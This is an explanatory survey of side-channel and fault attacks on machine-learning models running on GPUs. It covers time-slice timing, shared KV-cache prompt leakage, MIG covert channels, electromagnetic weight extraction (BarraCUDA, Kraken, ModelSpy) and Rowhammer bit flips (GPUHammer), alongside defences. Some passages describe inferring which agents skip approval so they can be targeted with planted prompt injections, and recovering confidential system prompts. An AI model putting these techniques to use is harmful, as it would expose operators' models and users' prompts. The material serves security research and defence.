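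Some cards still had no confirmed fix by early 2026. When AMD last revised its LeftoverLocals bulletin, in July 2025, several older Radeon cards lacked a Windows driver that AMD planned to release in October. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, revised in February 2026, covers a related leak of image data from registers, which the new mode also fixes. It lists drivers released in January 2026 for several embedded processors, but still gives only target dates in late 2025 for the older Radeon cards. The status of Apple and Qualcomm fixes is less clear because CERT/CC last updated its record on 17 January 2024, the day after publication.

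Even when an administrator turns the mode on, it protects only data that a program has left behind. Host malware with root can switch the mode off. A co-tenant that finds only zeros in local memory may still learn about a model by timing its own work while the model runs.

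## Timing attacks between programs on a shared GPU

On a shared GPU, how long a program takes depends partly on what the other program is doing, so one program can learn about another by timing its own work. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used such delays to identify neural networks that another program was training.

A delay reveals little by itself, so in most of these attacks the attacker first runs the likely models on similar hardware and records the delays each one causes. The attacker then compares the victim's delays with these recordings. This method can only identify models whose delays the attacker has already recorded.

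### Earlier attacks through performance counters

GPUs count events such as memory accesses so that developers can see why a program is slow. Kim and colleagues recount that in 2018 Naghibijouybari and colleagues used these performance counters to infer the number of neurons in a small network that shared their GPU. NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to privileged users. In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei, Zhang and colleagues got around the restriction by installing an older driver in a virtual machine. They inferred design settings of three networks, including the image classifier VGG16, while another virtual machine trained them on the same GPU.

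An operator can prevent both attacks by keeping the counters closed to customers. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH doesn't use them.

### How TIMESLICE-SANDWICH works

NVIDIA GPUs use time-slicing by default, so only one program runs during each slice. NVIDIA has not fully disclosed how long a slice can last, so Kim and colleagues measured it by timing an empty loop alone and then alongside another program. Loops of up to 2 milliseconds took the same time in both cases. Loops of 2.1 milliseconds or more took longer alongside the other program, because the GPU paused them to let that program run. A slice therefore lasts at most about 2 milliseconds, and it ends sooner if the program finishes its work.

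The attack on an RTX 3080 uses a loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds to run. The GPU runs the first 2.1 milliseconds of the loop, switches to the victim for one slice, and then returns to the loop for the remaining 0.4. The attacker times the whole loop with ordinary functions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which have a resolution of half a microsecond. Measuring adds about 0.2 milliseconds. If the victim's slice lasts 0.5 milliseconds, the attacker measures 2.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.2 milliseconds. Subtracting 2.7 from each measurement gives the length of the victim's slice.

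Thousands of repetitions produce a series of slice lengths. Training repeats the same routines for every batch of images, and routines for larger layers take longer, so the series contains a recurring pattern that depends on the network's layers. For example, VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its pattern contained more measurements of around 4.5 milliseconds. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's output, added measurements between 3 and 4 milliseconds. The series doesn't directly list the layers, because the GPU splits long routines across several slices and a measurement doesn't show which routine was running.

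### What "recovery" means

Kim and colleagues recorded the patterns of 20 well-known image networks and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The victim then trained one of the 20 on 4,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and the researchers used the classifier to identify which one. This is what they mean by recovering a neural network. A random guess would be right 5% of the time. The classifier would have labeled any network outside the list as one of the 20.

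The reported average F1 score is 94.40%. F1 combines precision (how often the classifier was right when it named a network) with recall (how often it recognised a network that the victim was training). The table gives the score for each GPU in per cent.

| GPU | Generation | Victim uses the images from the attacker's recordings | Victim uses other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | Turing (2018) | 94.90 | 94.04 |
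| RTX 3080 | Ampere (2020) | 93.73 | 93.53 |
| RTX 4090 | Ada Lovelace (2022) | 95.75 | 94.43 |

The attack does not reveal weight values, because the time a GPU takes to multiply two matrices depends mostly on their size and hardly at all on the numbers in them. This is consistent with the small difference between the last two columns, since new images change the numbers but not the layers. Knowing the architecture can still help an attacker who has some other form of access. Jain and colleagues, for example, needed to know it to rebuild models from raw GPU memory.

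All three GPUs are consumer cards, and the victim was always training a network. Training repeats the same steps for a long time, which gives the attacker many chances. Kim and colleagues did not test a model answering users' requests.

Other programs on the GPU also made the attack less accurate. With one to three other programs running on the RTX 4090, the average score was 85.87% if the same number had been running when the attacker made the recordings. If the number was different, the average fell to 67.67%, with a worst case of 50.16%. An attacker can estimate how many programs are running with NVIDIA's monitoring tool, but on a busy server the number may change during the attack.

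### Inferring an agent's approval setting

Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySniff*, adapted the same probe to tell apart two configurations of a single model acting as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as file access. An agent's operator can tell it, in instructions hidden from users, either to ask for approval before consequential actions or to go ahead without asking. Knowing which agents don't ask would help an attacker choose targets for malicious instructions planted in web pages or documents that the agents read.

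The hidden instruction affected timing because the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. The selection depends on the token's activations, which depend on all the preceding text, including the hidden instruction. The serving software ran each selected expert as a separate piece of work, so the processing time depended on which experts were selected. Both versions of the instruction had the same number of tokens, and the software had cached them before the measurements began. In one set of tests, the model processed requests about 83 milliseconds faster on average under the cautious setting.

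The main test covered 120 scenarios on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. When nobody had approved the action, the attacker identified the setting with 94.17% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all conditions, accuracy was 88.82% on tasks where both settings led to the same decision, so the attacker could learn something that the agent's behaviour did not reveal.

The attacker needed a lot of information in advance:

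- the model and the wording of both candidate instructions
- the exact tasks and the order of the requests
- which requests came from the same deployment
- recordings of both settings on the same GPU

The attack also required that no third program be running. It was easy to notice because the probe raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. With longer pauses between probes, the response time fell to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy dropped to 62.5%.

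The leak may also depend on the serving software. Fu and colleagues recorded 360 steps of vLLM, a widely used serving program that combines the experts' work into fixed routines, and found the same sequence of 216 routines in every step. This suggests that vLLM would leak less. But they did not attack vLLM, and they recorded token generation, whereas their attack times prompt processing.

The researchers also tried removing the rule from the prompt and having a separate program apply it to the model's proposed actions. The attacker's accuracy then fell to about chance. In their test, this program received reliable information about what each action was and whether someone had authorised it. An agent with open-ended tools would have to establish this itself.

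### Attacks from a different GPU

A customer who rents a whole GPU doesn't take turns on it with other customers, but GPUs in one server still share other hardware. Many servers join their GPUs with NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. *Spy in the GPU-box* showed that a program could use such links to compete for another GPU's L2 cache and time the result. *NVBleed* (2025) found that the timing of traffic on NVLink itself leaks information.

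*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a timing attack between GPUs that needs no link between them. An ordinary program on the attacker's GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in the server's main memory and timed the reads. These reads slowed down when a victim on another GPU wrote to many different pages of main memory.

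The delay depended more on the number of pages written than on the amount of data. At 4 GB per second, writes spread over a large region delayed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while the same traffic to a small region had almost no effect. Song and colleagues attribute this to the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device may access. The IOMMU looks up each page in tables stored in main memory, and in their explanation these lookups compete with the attacker's reads. The delay disappeared when they switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it back on. However, they did not observe the lookups directly, and switching off the IOMMU may have had other effects.

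The researchers attacked language models that kept some of their weights in main memory, as operators do when a model doesn't fit on the GPU. These models wrote to main memory continuously while generating text, so the length of the slowdown revealed the length of the answer. When the researchers fixed the answer lengths in advance, the attacker could rank answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. When the model decided where to stop, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. These figures count only runs in which the attacker could tell where each request began and ended, which was six out of nine runs for the three larger models.

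The attacker could sometimes also tell that a model had refused a request, because a refusal is often shorter than an answer. Detection was 95.5% accurate on a small Qwen model but did not work at all on Mistral-7B, which answered forbidden questions at full length.

The attack works only if main memory is already busy or the attacker creates the load. It also needs a gap of about two seconds between requests, which a popular service wouldn't have. Song and colleagues detected nothing in any of the four configurations they tried of vLLM with LMCache, which moves the KV cache to main memory. They think the writes came in bursts too short to cause a measurable delay. The attack therefore mainly threatens lightly used services that keep weights in main memory to save money.

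A provider can prevent this timing attack by putting customers on different memory controllers, the circuits that handle access to main memory. On a server with two processors, each with its own controller, a victim delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones.

### Finding zero weights through Intel AMX

Timing can reveal something about the weights if the hardware works faster on some numbers than on others. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found such a difference in AMX, a unit for multiplying matrices in recent Intel server CPUs. A thousand multiplications took 54,005 clock cycles on average when the matrices contained no zeros, and 38,747 when they contained only zeros. The unit apparently skips some of the work for zeros.

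The attacker was an ordinary user on the same server who could send inputs to the model and time its replies. Changing an input from zero to another number slows the multiplication only if the weight isn't zero, because a zero weight makes the product zero whatever the input. The attacker sent random patterns of zero and non-zero inputs, each paired with its opposite, and kept a score for every weight. After five minutes, 60% of the results were correct. After 50 minutes, the attacker knew which of the 64 weights were zero.

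The attack reveals only which weights are zero, known as the sparsity pattern, and not the values of the others. The network had a single layer, so the attacker directly controlled every number that the weights multiplied. In a deeper network, the attacker directly controls only the inputs to the first layer. Even if the attacker could control the inputs to every layer, testing 70 billion weights at the same rate would take about 100,000 years.

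Isolation doesn't remove this leak, because the delay comes from the victim's own multiplication. Dizani and colleagues argue that Intel's SGX would not help either, since AMX runs at the same speed inside it. They propose keeping the AMX unit active, because they found a significant timing difference only when it had been idle. This would increase power consumption by 2.59% to 12.33%, depending on how idle the unit would otherwise be.

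### Users' prompts in a shared KV cache

The KV cache can leak text to someone who runs no program on the server. When two requests begin with the same text, many services compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them for the second request, so the second answer starts sooner. An attacker with an ordinary account can send a guess and time the first token of the reply. An unusually fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

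The attacker can then extend a correct guess a little at a time, which takes far fewer attempts than guessing a whole prompt at once. Prompts built from a known template are the easiest targets, because the attacker may need to guess only a name or a diagnosis. The attacker's own requests also enter the cache, so repeating a guess to average out network delays can produce a false match.

*InputSnatch* is a timing attack on users' inputs. Fu and colleagues report that another attack, Early Bird, recovered parts of confidential system prompts, the instructions an operator places before every conversation. Some services also reuse cached text from the middle of a prompt, such as a document the software has looked up. Song and colleagues describe SpliceLeak, which recovers private prompts by timing this reuse.

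Keeping a separate cache for each user stops one user from testing guesses against another's prompts. The service then has to recompute the cache for text that many users share, which takes time and GPU memory. An operator could avoid some of this work by sharing only the cache for the system prompt, but users could then test guesses about the system prompt, as in Early Bird. Sharing that cache is safe only if the system prompt contains nothing secret.

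### How well MIG separates neighbours

When Kim and colleagues reported TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, NVIDIA replied that such leaks are hard to eliminate without greatly reducing performance. It recommended MIG or its confidential computing mode for sensitive work. MIG seems to stop this attack. When Fu and colleagues ran their probe in a neighbouring MIG instance, it detected no activity. In all their successful attacks on MIG hardware, the attacker and victim shared an instance.

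Other parts of the GPU remain shared under MIG. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) found that all instances on Ampere GPUs share the last level of the translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), which store recently used page table entries so that the GPU doesn't have to look them up again. This contradicted NVIDIA's statement that each instance has its own isolated path through the entire memory system. A program can fill the shared level and slow down memory accesses by programs in other instances. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), a performance study, also found this slowdown.

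Zhang and colleagues mainly used the shared buffer as a covert channel, in which a program in the victim's instance deliberately sends data to the attacker. On Puzl Cloud, a commercial service, they sent up to 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. Malware that has reached the model but has no network connection could use such a channel to send data out. At that speed, sending the 140 GB of weights in Llama 3 70B would take about 14 months, but sending the text of a thousand-token conversation would take about a second.

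Without a cooperating sender, the shared buffer reveals much less, because ordinary programs rarely need its last level. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues could still tell which of six machine learning frameworks a neighbouring program was using. They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had received no update when they published.

NVIDIA changed MIG for the H100, but *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes a leak there too. The leak comes from memory barriers, which are commands that keep memory operations in order. The GPU issues one whenever a program launches a routine, and the barrier briefly slows a certain type of read in the other instances as well. An attacker can therefore tell when a neighbour launches routines, even though each instance has its own part of the L2 cache.

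This attack needs no cooperation from the victim. Different language models launch routines in different patterns, so the attacker can work out which model is running. The pattern also differs between processing a prompt and generating an answer, and Gu and colleagues used the length of each phase to estimate the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer. They could not test MIG with NVIDIA's confidential computing mode because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supports both together.

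Power consumption can carry data between instances too. Fu and colleagues had a program in one instance of an A100 alternate between working and idling, while a program in another instance read the whole card's power consumption through NVIDIA's monitoring interface. The second program received all 25,920 bits correctly, at about two bits per second. A provider could prevent this by blocking customers' access to the interface.

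### Coarser timers and other scheduling

Making timers less precise is a weak defence against TIMESLICE-SANDWICH. The slices the attacker compares differ by tenths of a millisecond or more, hundreds of times the resolution of the CUDA timer. A timer coarse enough to hide these differences would be of little use to developers, and Kim and colleagues expect attackers to find other ways to measure time.

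They also suggest giving every program slices of equal length. This would work only if the GPU stayed idle for the rest of a slice when a program finished early, which would waste the time that sharing is meant to save. Under MPS, two CUDA programs can run at once instead of taking turns, and in their tests the telltale slices disappeared. But the programs still share caches and memory bandwidth, which other timing attacks can use. Graphics programs still take turns with CUDA programs under MPS, and the probe identified websites open in Chrome with over 90% accuracy on all three cards.

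Renting the whole GPU removes the shared time slices, TLBs and memory barriers. This is mainly a problem for operators of small models, who must either pay for capacity they don't use or accept that another tenant may learn which model they run and roughly how long its answers are. Exclusive use doesn't protect a KV cache shared between users of the same service, because an attacker only needs an account with that service. It also doesn't stop someone close enough to the card from measuring its electromagnetic emissions.

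## BarraCUDA: weights recovered from electromagnetic emissions

A chip gives off weak electromagnetic emissions that vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. In *BarraCUDA*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used these emissions to recover exact weights from an NVIDIA GPU. They know of no earlier physical side-channel attack that did this on a GPU. The attacker needs no account or program on the machine but must place a probe right beside the chip. Attacks from further away have so far recovered much less.

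### Why emissions depend on the data

A chip represents each bit by a high or low voltage. Switching a bit moves a small electric charge, and the moving charge produces an electromagnetic field. When a GPU overwrites a register, only the bits that differ between the old and new values switch. The emission gets stronger as the number of differing bits, called the Hamming distance, increases.

One register contributes very little to the total emissions because many other circuits switch at the same time. The attacker therefore records the emissions repeatedly, collecting recordings called traces, while the chip processes different inputs. Over enough traces, the unrelated activity tends to cancel out.

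### Finding a weight by correlation

Suppose a chip multiplies a known input by a secret weight and writes the product into a register that contains only zeros. The attacker knows that the weight is 3, 5 or 7. For each candidate, the attacker computes the product and counts the ones in its binary form, which are the bits that switch. If the input is 3 and the weight is 5, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so four bits switch.

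The table shows these predictions for six inputs. The measurements in the last column are invented, with a little noise.

| Input | Bits switched if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7 | Measured emission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 16.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15.7 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20.1 |
| 13 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 14.0 |
| **Correlation with the measurements** | −0.48 | 0.99 | −0.11 | |

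A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and a correlation near 0 means they have no linear relationship. The predictions for 5 match the measurements almost perfectly, so the attacker keeps 5. With only the first five inputs, the wrong value 7 would have scored 0.82. Because a wrong value can score this high on a few inputs, a noisy chip requires many traces.

A real network adds up many products. In an image network, a convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds the results. In the simplest case, the GPU adds one product at a time to a running total in a register:

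s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j × x_j

Here x_j is the known input, w_j is the secret weight and s_j is the running total. The attacker finds the first weight, uses it to calculate the first total for every input, and can then predict how many bits will switch for each candidate second weight. The attacker repeats this step for the third weight and each one after it.

These partial sums make the attack feasible because they let the attacker recover weights one at a time. Horváth and colleagues searched 16-bit weights between −5 and 5, a range with 35,330 possible values. Finding the nine weights of a small kernel this way takes about 318,000 guesses. If only the final total leaked, the attacker would have to search about 10^41 combinations of all nine weights.

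### What BarraCUDA recovered

BarraCUDA targets the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, small NVIDIA computers for products such as robots and cameras. The attacker has physical access to the device, knows the network's architecture, can see its inputs, and has a second device of the same type to practise on.

The practice device is necessary because the order of the additions depends on the software and the chip. The networks ran on TensorRT, NVIDIA's closed-source software for running trained models. Horváth and colleagues used an NVIDIA tool to translate its GPU code into readable instructions and worked out the order from those. They then ran the practice device with one weight fixed and again with that weight changing at random. The weight was leaking wherever the two sets of traces differed statistically.

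To measure the emissions, the researchers removed the heatsink, cooled the board with a fan and placed a probe between capacitors next to the chip. In the first version of the paper, from 2023, they attacked a tiny test network. In a 2024 revision, they attacked EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image classifier.

| | Jetson Nano (2023) | Jetson Nano (2024) | Jetson Orin Nano (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
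| Network | Two-layer test network | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B0 |
| Weight format | 16-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Layers recovered | Both | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 12 | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces | 15 million | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |

Collecting and processing the 15 million traces took 10 days, at about 17 traces per second. At that rate, 20 million would take 13 days. The 8-bit weights were easier to recover because each has only 256 possible values, and 300,000 traces were enough on average.

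EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, so 9,564 is less than 0.2% of the model. The count of 9,564 is uncertain. It comes from the paper's summary of results, but the paper also describes the experiment as extracting "a kernel" from the first two layers, which would be far fewer parameters. The model's weights were random rather than trained.

Weights in deeper layers were harder to recover on the Orin Nano. Its 8-bit instruction adds four products at once, so each partial sum usually depends on four unknown weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The first layer didn't have this problem because its input had only one channel, as in a black-and-white image. Horváth and colleagues also avoided it in a separate test layer by setting three of every four inputs to zero. But in a deeper layer, the inputs are the previous layer's outputs, which the attacker can't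 set directly. The group suggested selecting traces in which the right inputs happened to be zero, but did not show that this works.

BarraCUDA concludes that extracting a full model was beyond the researchers' computing resources but within those of a well-funded company or state. NVIDIA classified the problem as low severity in November 2023 and advised users to prevent physical access. That advice suits a data centre better than a Jetson inside a product, because the customer who owns the device may be the attacker.

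### Kraken: predicting a whole group of threads

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the GPU units that do most of the matrix multiplication in language models. Four of the five researchers had worked on BarraCUDA.

A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. BarraCUDA predicted the emissions of a single thread and treated the others as noise. But the threads in a warp run the same instruction together, and many of them use the same weight with different inputs. On the Orin Nano, a single Tensor Core instruction produced 16 sums that depended on the same weight. Horvath and colleagues added up the predicted bit changes for all 16, which turned much of the noise into useful signal.

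Kraken recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. It says BarraCUDA needed "millions", but that figure applies to BarraCUDA's 16-bit attack. For 8-bit weights on the same type of board, BarraCUDA averaged 300,000, so the improvement was threefold at best. Kraken's target was harder, though, because the GPU ran at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz and the Tensor Cores do more work in parallel.

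The group further reduced the number of traces it needed by combining several moments from each one. A kernel reuses its weights at every position in the image, so a single trace contains many emissions that depend on the same weight. When the group combined three of these, the correct value for one weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces. They had set three of every four inputs to zero, as in BarraCUDA's test layer.

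### A language model measured from a metre away

All these attacks used a probe close to the chip. In a separate experiment, Horvath and colleagues pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090 while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small public language model. A software-defined radio, which digitises radio signals for a computer to process, recorded the emissions near the GPU's clock frequency. The antenna was 25 cm from the chip in one setup and 100 cm away in another, with a pane of glass in between.

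The signal clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, and it differed statistically between fixed and random inputs. At 25 cm, changing a single weight at random produced a detectable difference over 300,000 traces. The emissions therefore contain some information about the weights, but detecting a difference is much weaker evidence than recovering a weight's value.

The researchers tried to recover one weight from each of three matrices in the first layer. They assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights that the GPU combines with each target weight, which left 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces from 100 cm away, the attack identified one weight correctly, while the correct values for the other two ranked fifth and twelfth. Horvath and colleagues call the attack a proof of concept and say that exploiting the leak isn't yet practical.

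### ModelSpy: inferring the architecture through a wall

An attacker who only wants the architecture can work from much further away. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSpy, an attack that uses an antenna and a radio small enough to hide in a backpack. It measures changes in the strength of the GPU's emissions as the GPU reads and writes its memory. Different layers use memory in different patterns, so the signal changes when one layer ends and the next begins.

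ModelSpy uses a neural network to translate these signals into a list of layers. Labelling radio recordings by hand would have been slow, so the network was first trained on memory-access records from NVIDIA's profiling software for 2,300 architectures, then refined with radio signals from another 260. The software timing attack TIMESLICE-SANDWICH could only pick from 20 known networks, but ModelSpy can describe architectures outside its training data, provided it was trained on the same types of layer.

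Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy on 260 new architectures running on five consumer cards, from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 4060 Ti, with the antenna a metre away by default. It identified the correct layer type for 97.6% of the time steps in the signal and recovered 94.0% of layer settings, such as kernel size, correctly. The inferred list of layers was less accurate than these figures suggest, because a long layer contributes many time steps. Correcting the list took an average of 14 changes per 100 layers, and 20 for the 101-layer ResNet-101.

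ModelSpy's accuracy fell with distance. On an RTX 3060 Ti, it labelled 86.7% of time steps correctly at 5 metres and 42.3% at 7 metres. Its accuracy on layer settings was 81.7% at 5 metres. A concrete wall had less effect than distance, lowering accuracy on layer settings from 88.4% to 85.7%.

The GPU model mattered more. When the researchers trained ModelSpy on one generation of cards and tested it on the other, it labelled only 70.5% of time steps correctly on average. The victim networks also processed at least 64 inputs at a time, which makes each layer run longer and probably makes it easier to recognise.

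ModelSpy recovers a model's architecture but not its weights. Xiao and colleagues trained four of the reconstructed image networks from scratch and came within about one percentage point of the originals' accuracy, but only because they had the same training data. An attacker could more realistically use the architecture to build a substitute model and search it for inputs that fool the original. Knowing the architecture raised the success rate of such attacks by roughly 20 percentage points over using a mix of standard substitutes.

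The group also recorded signals from a card running Llama and could make out the model's repeating structure. Signals from a large language model spread over several GPUs would be harder to interpret because they overlap. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating them with several antennas but have not tried this.

### Could an attacker recover billions of weights?

No published attack has recovered anything close to a full language model from its emissions. Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University wrote in Computer Architecture Today in April 2026 that no existing side channel can reliably recover billions of weights.

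If every weight needed its own 100,000 traces, the lower of Kraken's averages, a model with 70 billion weights would require 7 × 10^15 traces. Collecting them at BarraCUDA's rate of 17 per second would take about 13 million years. Both totals are extrapolations.

This greatly overstates the measuring time, because one set of traces can be reanalysed for each weight, as Horváth and colleagues did. They expect that attacking more layers would not require more traces. The amount of analysis still grows with the number of weights. If each weight took a minute (an invented figure), analysing 70 billion weights would take one computer about 133,000 years, or 10,000 computers about 13 years.

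Larger GPUs make the attack harder. A data-centre GPU has over a hundred compute units, and Horváth and colleagues expect an attacker would have to locate them all and might need several probes. The attacker may also have to remove the heatsink while keeping the card from overheating and shutting down.

Horvath and colleagues reply that the attacker may not need all the weights. Many companies adapt a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. An attacker can download the public model and then extract only the added weights. For example, applying LoRA at rank 16, a common size, to two of the matrices in each layer of Llama 3 70B adds about 33 million weights. At one minute per weight, the analysis would take a thousand computers about three weeks.

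This is a good reason not to dismiss the attack, but a minute per weight is too low an estimate for the language model they measured. On the RTX 4090, each result in a register combines eight weights. Horvath and colleagues describe a way to isolate one weight that takes up to 2^44 guesses, about 500 million times as many as BarraCUDA needed. If BarraCUDA's guesses took a minute, recovering one weight this way would take up to about 950 years at the same rate.

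The method also requires the attacker to keep some of the layer's inputs constant. A language model's user can choose the tokens but not the individual numbers in their vectors. The researchers conclude that an attacker would have to target the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, an attack nobody has yet demonstrated.

Rakin suggests that an attacker could instead use approximate information, such as which weights are zero or whether they are positive or negative, to help train a copy that behaves like the original. The copy wouldn't need the same weights, but the attacker would still need suitable training data.

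### Encryption, masking and shielding

Memory encryption probably doesn't stop these attacks, although none of the three groups tested it. BarraCUDA and Kraken measure leakage from registers inside the compute units, where the numbers must be in plaintext. ModelSpy measures when and how heavily the GPU uses its memory, and encrypting the contents leaves that pattern largely unchanged. Memory encryption is meant to stop other attacks, such as tapping the connection to a memory module.

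**Masking** hides the values a chip processes. Instead of multiplying an input by the weight w, the chip picks a random number r, multiplies the input by w − r and by r, and adds the results. Each multiplication then involves a random number, so its emissions alone don't reveal the weight. This doubles the number of multiplications, and steps other than multiplication and addition can add even more computation. An attacker can also combine the emissions from both multiplications, a technique that cryptographers have long used against masking and that Kraken borrowed to reduce the number of traces needed.

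**Shuffling** randomizes the order of the multiplications, so the attacker doesn't know which weight caused which part of the trace. It also disrupts the regular memory reads that fast GPU code depends on. Horváth and colleagues warn that this kind of protection slows the model down but don't measure by how much. Neither BarraCUDA nor Kraken tested masking or shuffling on a GPU.

BarraCUDA also proposes a change with less overhead for 16-bit models. Many layers add a constant, called a bias, to the total at the end. If the GPU started the total at the bias instead of zero, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, from up to 4.3 billion combinations instead of 65,536. TensorRT's 8-bit code can't do this because it stores the bias in a different number format.

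Horvath and colleagues expect shielding the device with a metal enclosure to prevent attacks from a distance without any change to the software. Shielding does much less against an attacker who has the device and can open the enclosure.

Xiao and colleagues also considered drowning out the signal. A Wi-Fi access point a metre from the victim's computer lowered ModelSpy's accuracy on layer types from 97.1% to 88.4%, but a jammer strong enough to cover the whole range from 5 to 6 GHz would also disrupt nearby Wi-Fi. Running dummy models alongside the real one would hide its pattern but make answers much slower. For a model in a data centre, a metal enclosure and control over who can reach the server would probably cost less than either.

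## GPUHammer and GPUThor: flipping bits in a model's memory

Rapidly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A co-tenant can use it to change a model's weights without permission to write to them. Researchers have used Rowhammer to attack computers' main memory for over a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips in the memory of a discrete NVIDIA graphics card and used them to ruin the accuracy of image classifiers.

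NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory repair or detect a small number of flipped bits. In August 2026 the same three University of Toronto researchers and a fourth colleague published *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack that can cause more flips than ECC can repair. An attacker can carry out either attack by running an ordinary program on the GPU, without physical access.

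### Memory cells, refresh and Rowhammer

GPU memory and main memory are both DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the hardware has to refresh every row of cells regularly by reading the bits and writing them back at full strength. Lin and colleagues found that the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds.

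The A6000's memory has 384 banks, each with about 65,000 rows of 2 KB. Reading even one byte opens a whole row, and opening a row drains a little charge from cells in the rows beside it. Usually the next refresh restores the charge in time. But if a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can change so much that the chip reads the wrong value. The refresh then writes the wrong value back at full strength, and it stays there until a program overwrites it.

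On the A6000, the weakest cell flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row within one refresh period. Lin and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 139,000 openings for DDR3, an older type of main memory, and about 10,000 for its successor, DDR4.

Page tables don't prevent Rowhammer, because the attacker's program reads only its own memory. Those reads flip bits in the victim's memory because the two programs' rows are next to each other on the chip.

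Memory manufacturers have added a defence called target row refresh. The chip tracks rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a few rows at a time, and both GPUHammer and GPUThor got around the defence.

### Why one flipped bit can ruin a model

A common 16-bit number format has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For most numbers, the value is:

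(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

The weight 0.5 has an exponent field of 01110, which is binary for 14, and a fraction of zero, so its value is 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit flips.

| Flipped bit of the weight 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Fourth-highest fraction bit | 0.53125 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit (01110 → 01111) | 1 |
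| Top exponent bit (01110 → 11110) | 32,768 |

Each layer adds up many products of weights and activations. One product with a weight of 32,768 can be larger than all the others combined, and the following layers receive a meaningless number.

The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping that bit to 1 in one of these weights usually multiplies the weight by 65,536. A flip from 1 to 0 does much less harm, because only the few weights outside this range have a 1 there, and the flip shrinks them nearly to zero.

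Many language models use bfloat16, a different 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. Its top exponent bit is in the same position, and flipping it turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

### What GPUHammer did to image classifiers

Lin and colleagues tested four banks on each of three GPUs, with ECC off, for about 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on the A6000, with at least one in each tested bank, and none on an A100 with HBM2e memory or a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6. Four banks make up about 1% of the A6000's memory, so the whole card probably has hundreds of weak cells.

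Six of the eight flips went from 0 to 1. The researchers used four of these to attack five standard image networks with 16-bit weights. Because each weight starts at an even address, a given weak cell always holds the same bit position of whichever weight is stored there. Two of the four cells held the top exponent bit, and the other two held fraction bits.

The attacker couldn't choose which weight to damage. In each attempt, the researchers moved the model a random distance in memory so that the flip hit a different weight. They made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst result. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, for one exponent flip and one fraction flip.

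| Network | Before | After exponent flip | After fraction flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing. The attacker also needed only a few attempts. With the exponent flip, the models had lost on average 20% of their accuracy after two attempts and over 99% after eight.

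The same attack failed on 32-bit weights because none of the flips lined up with their top exponent bit. Lin and colleagues expect that searching more banks would reveal suitable cells.

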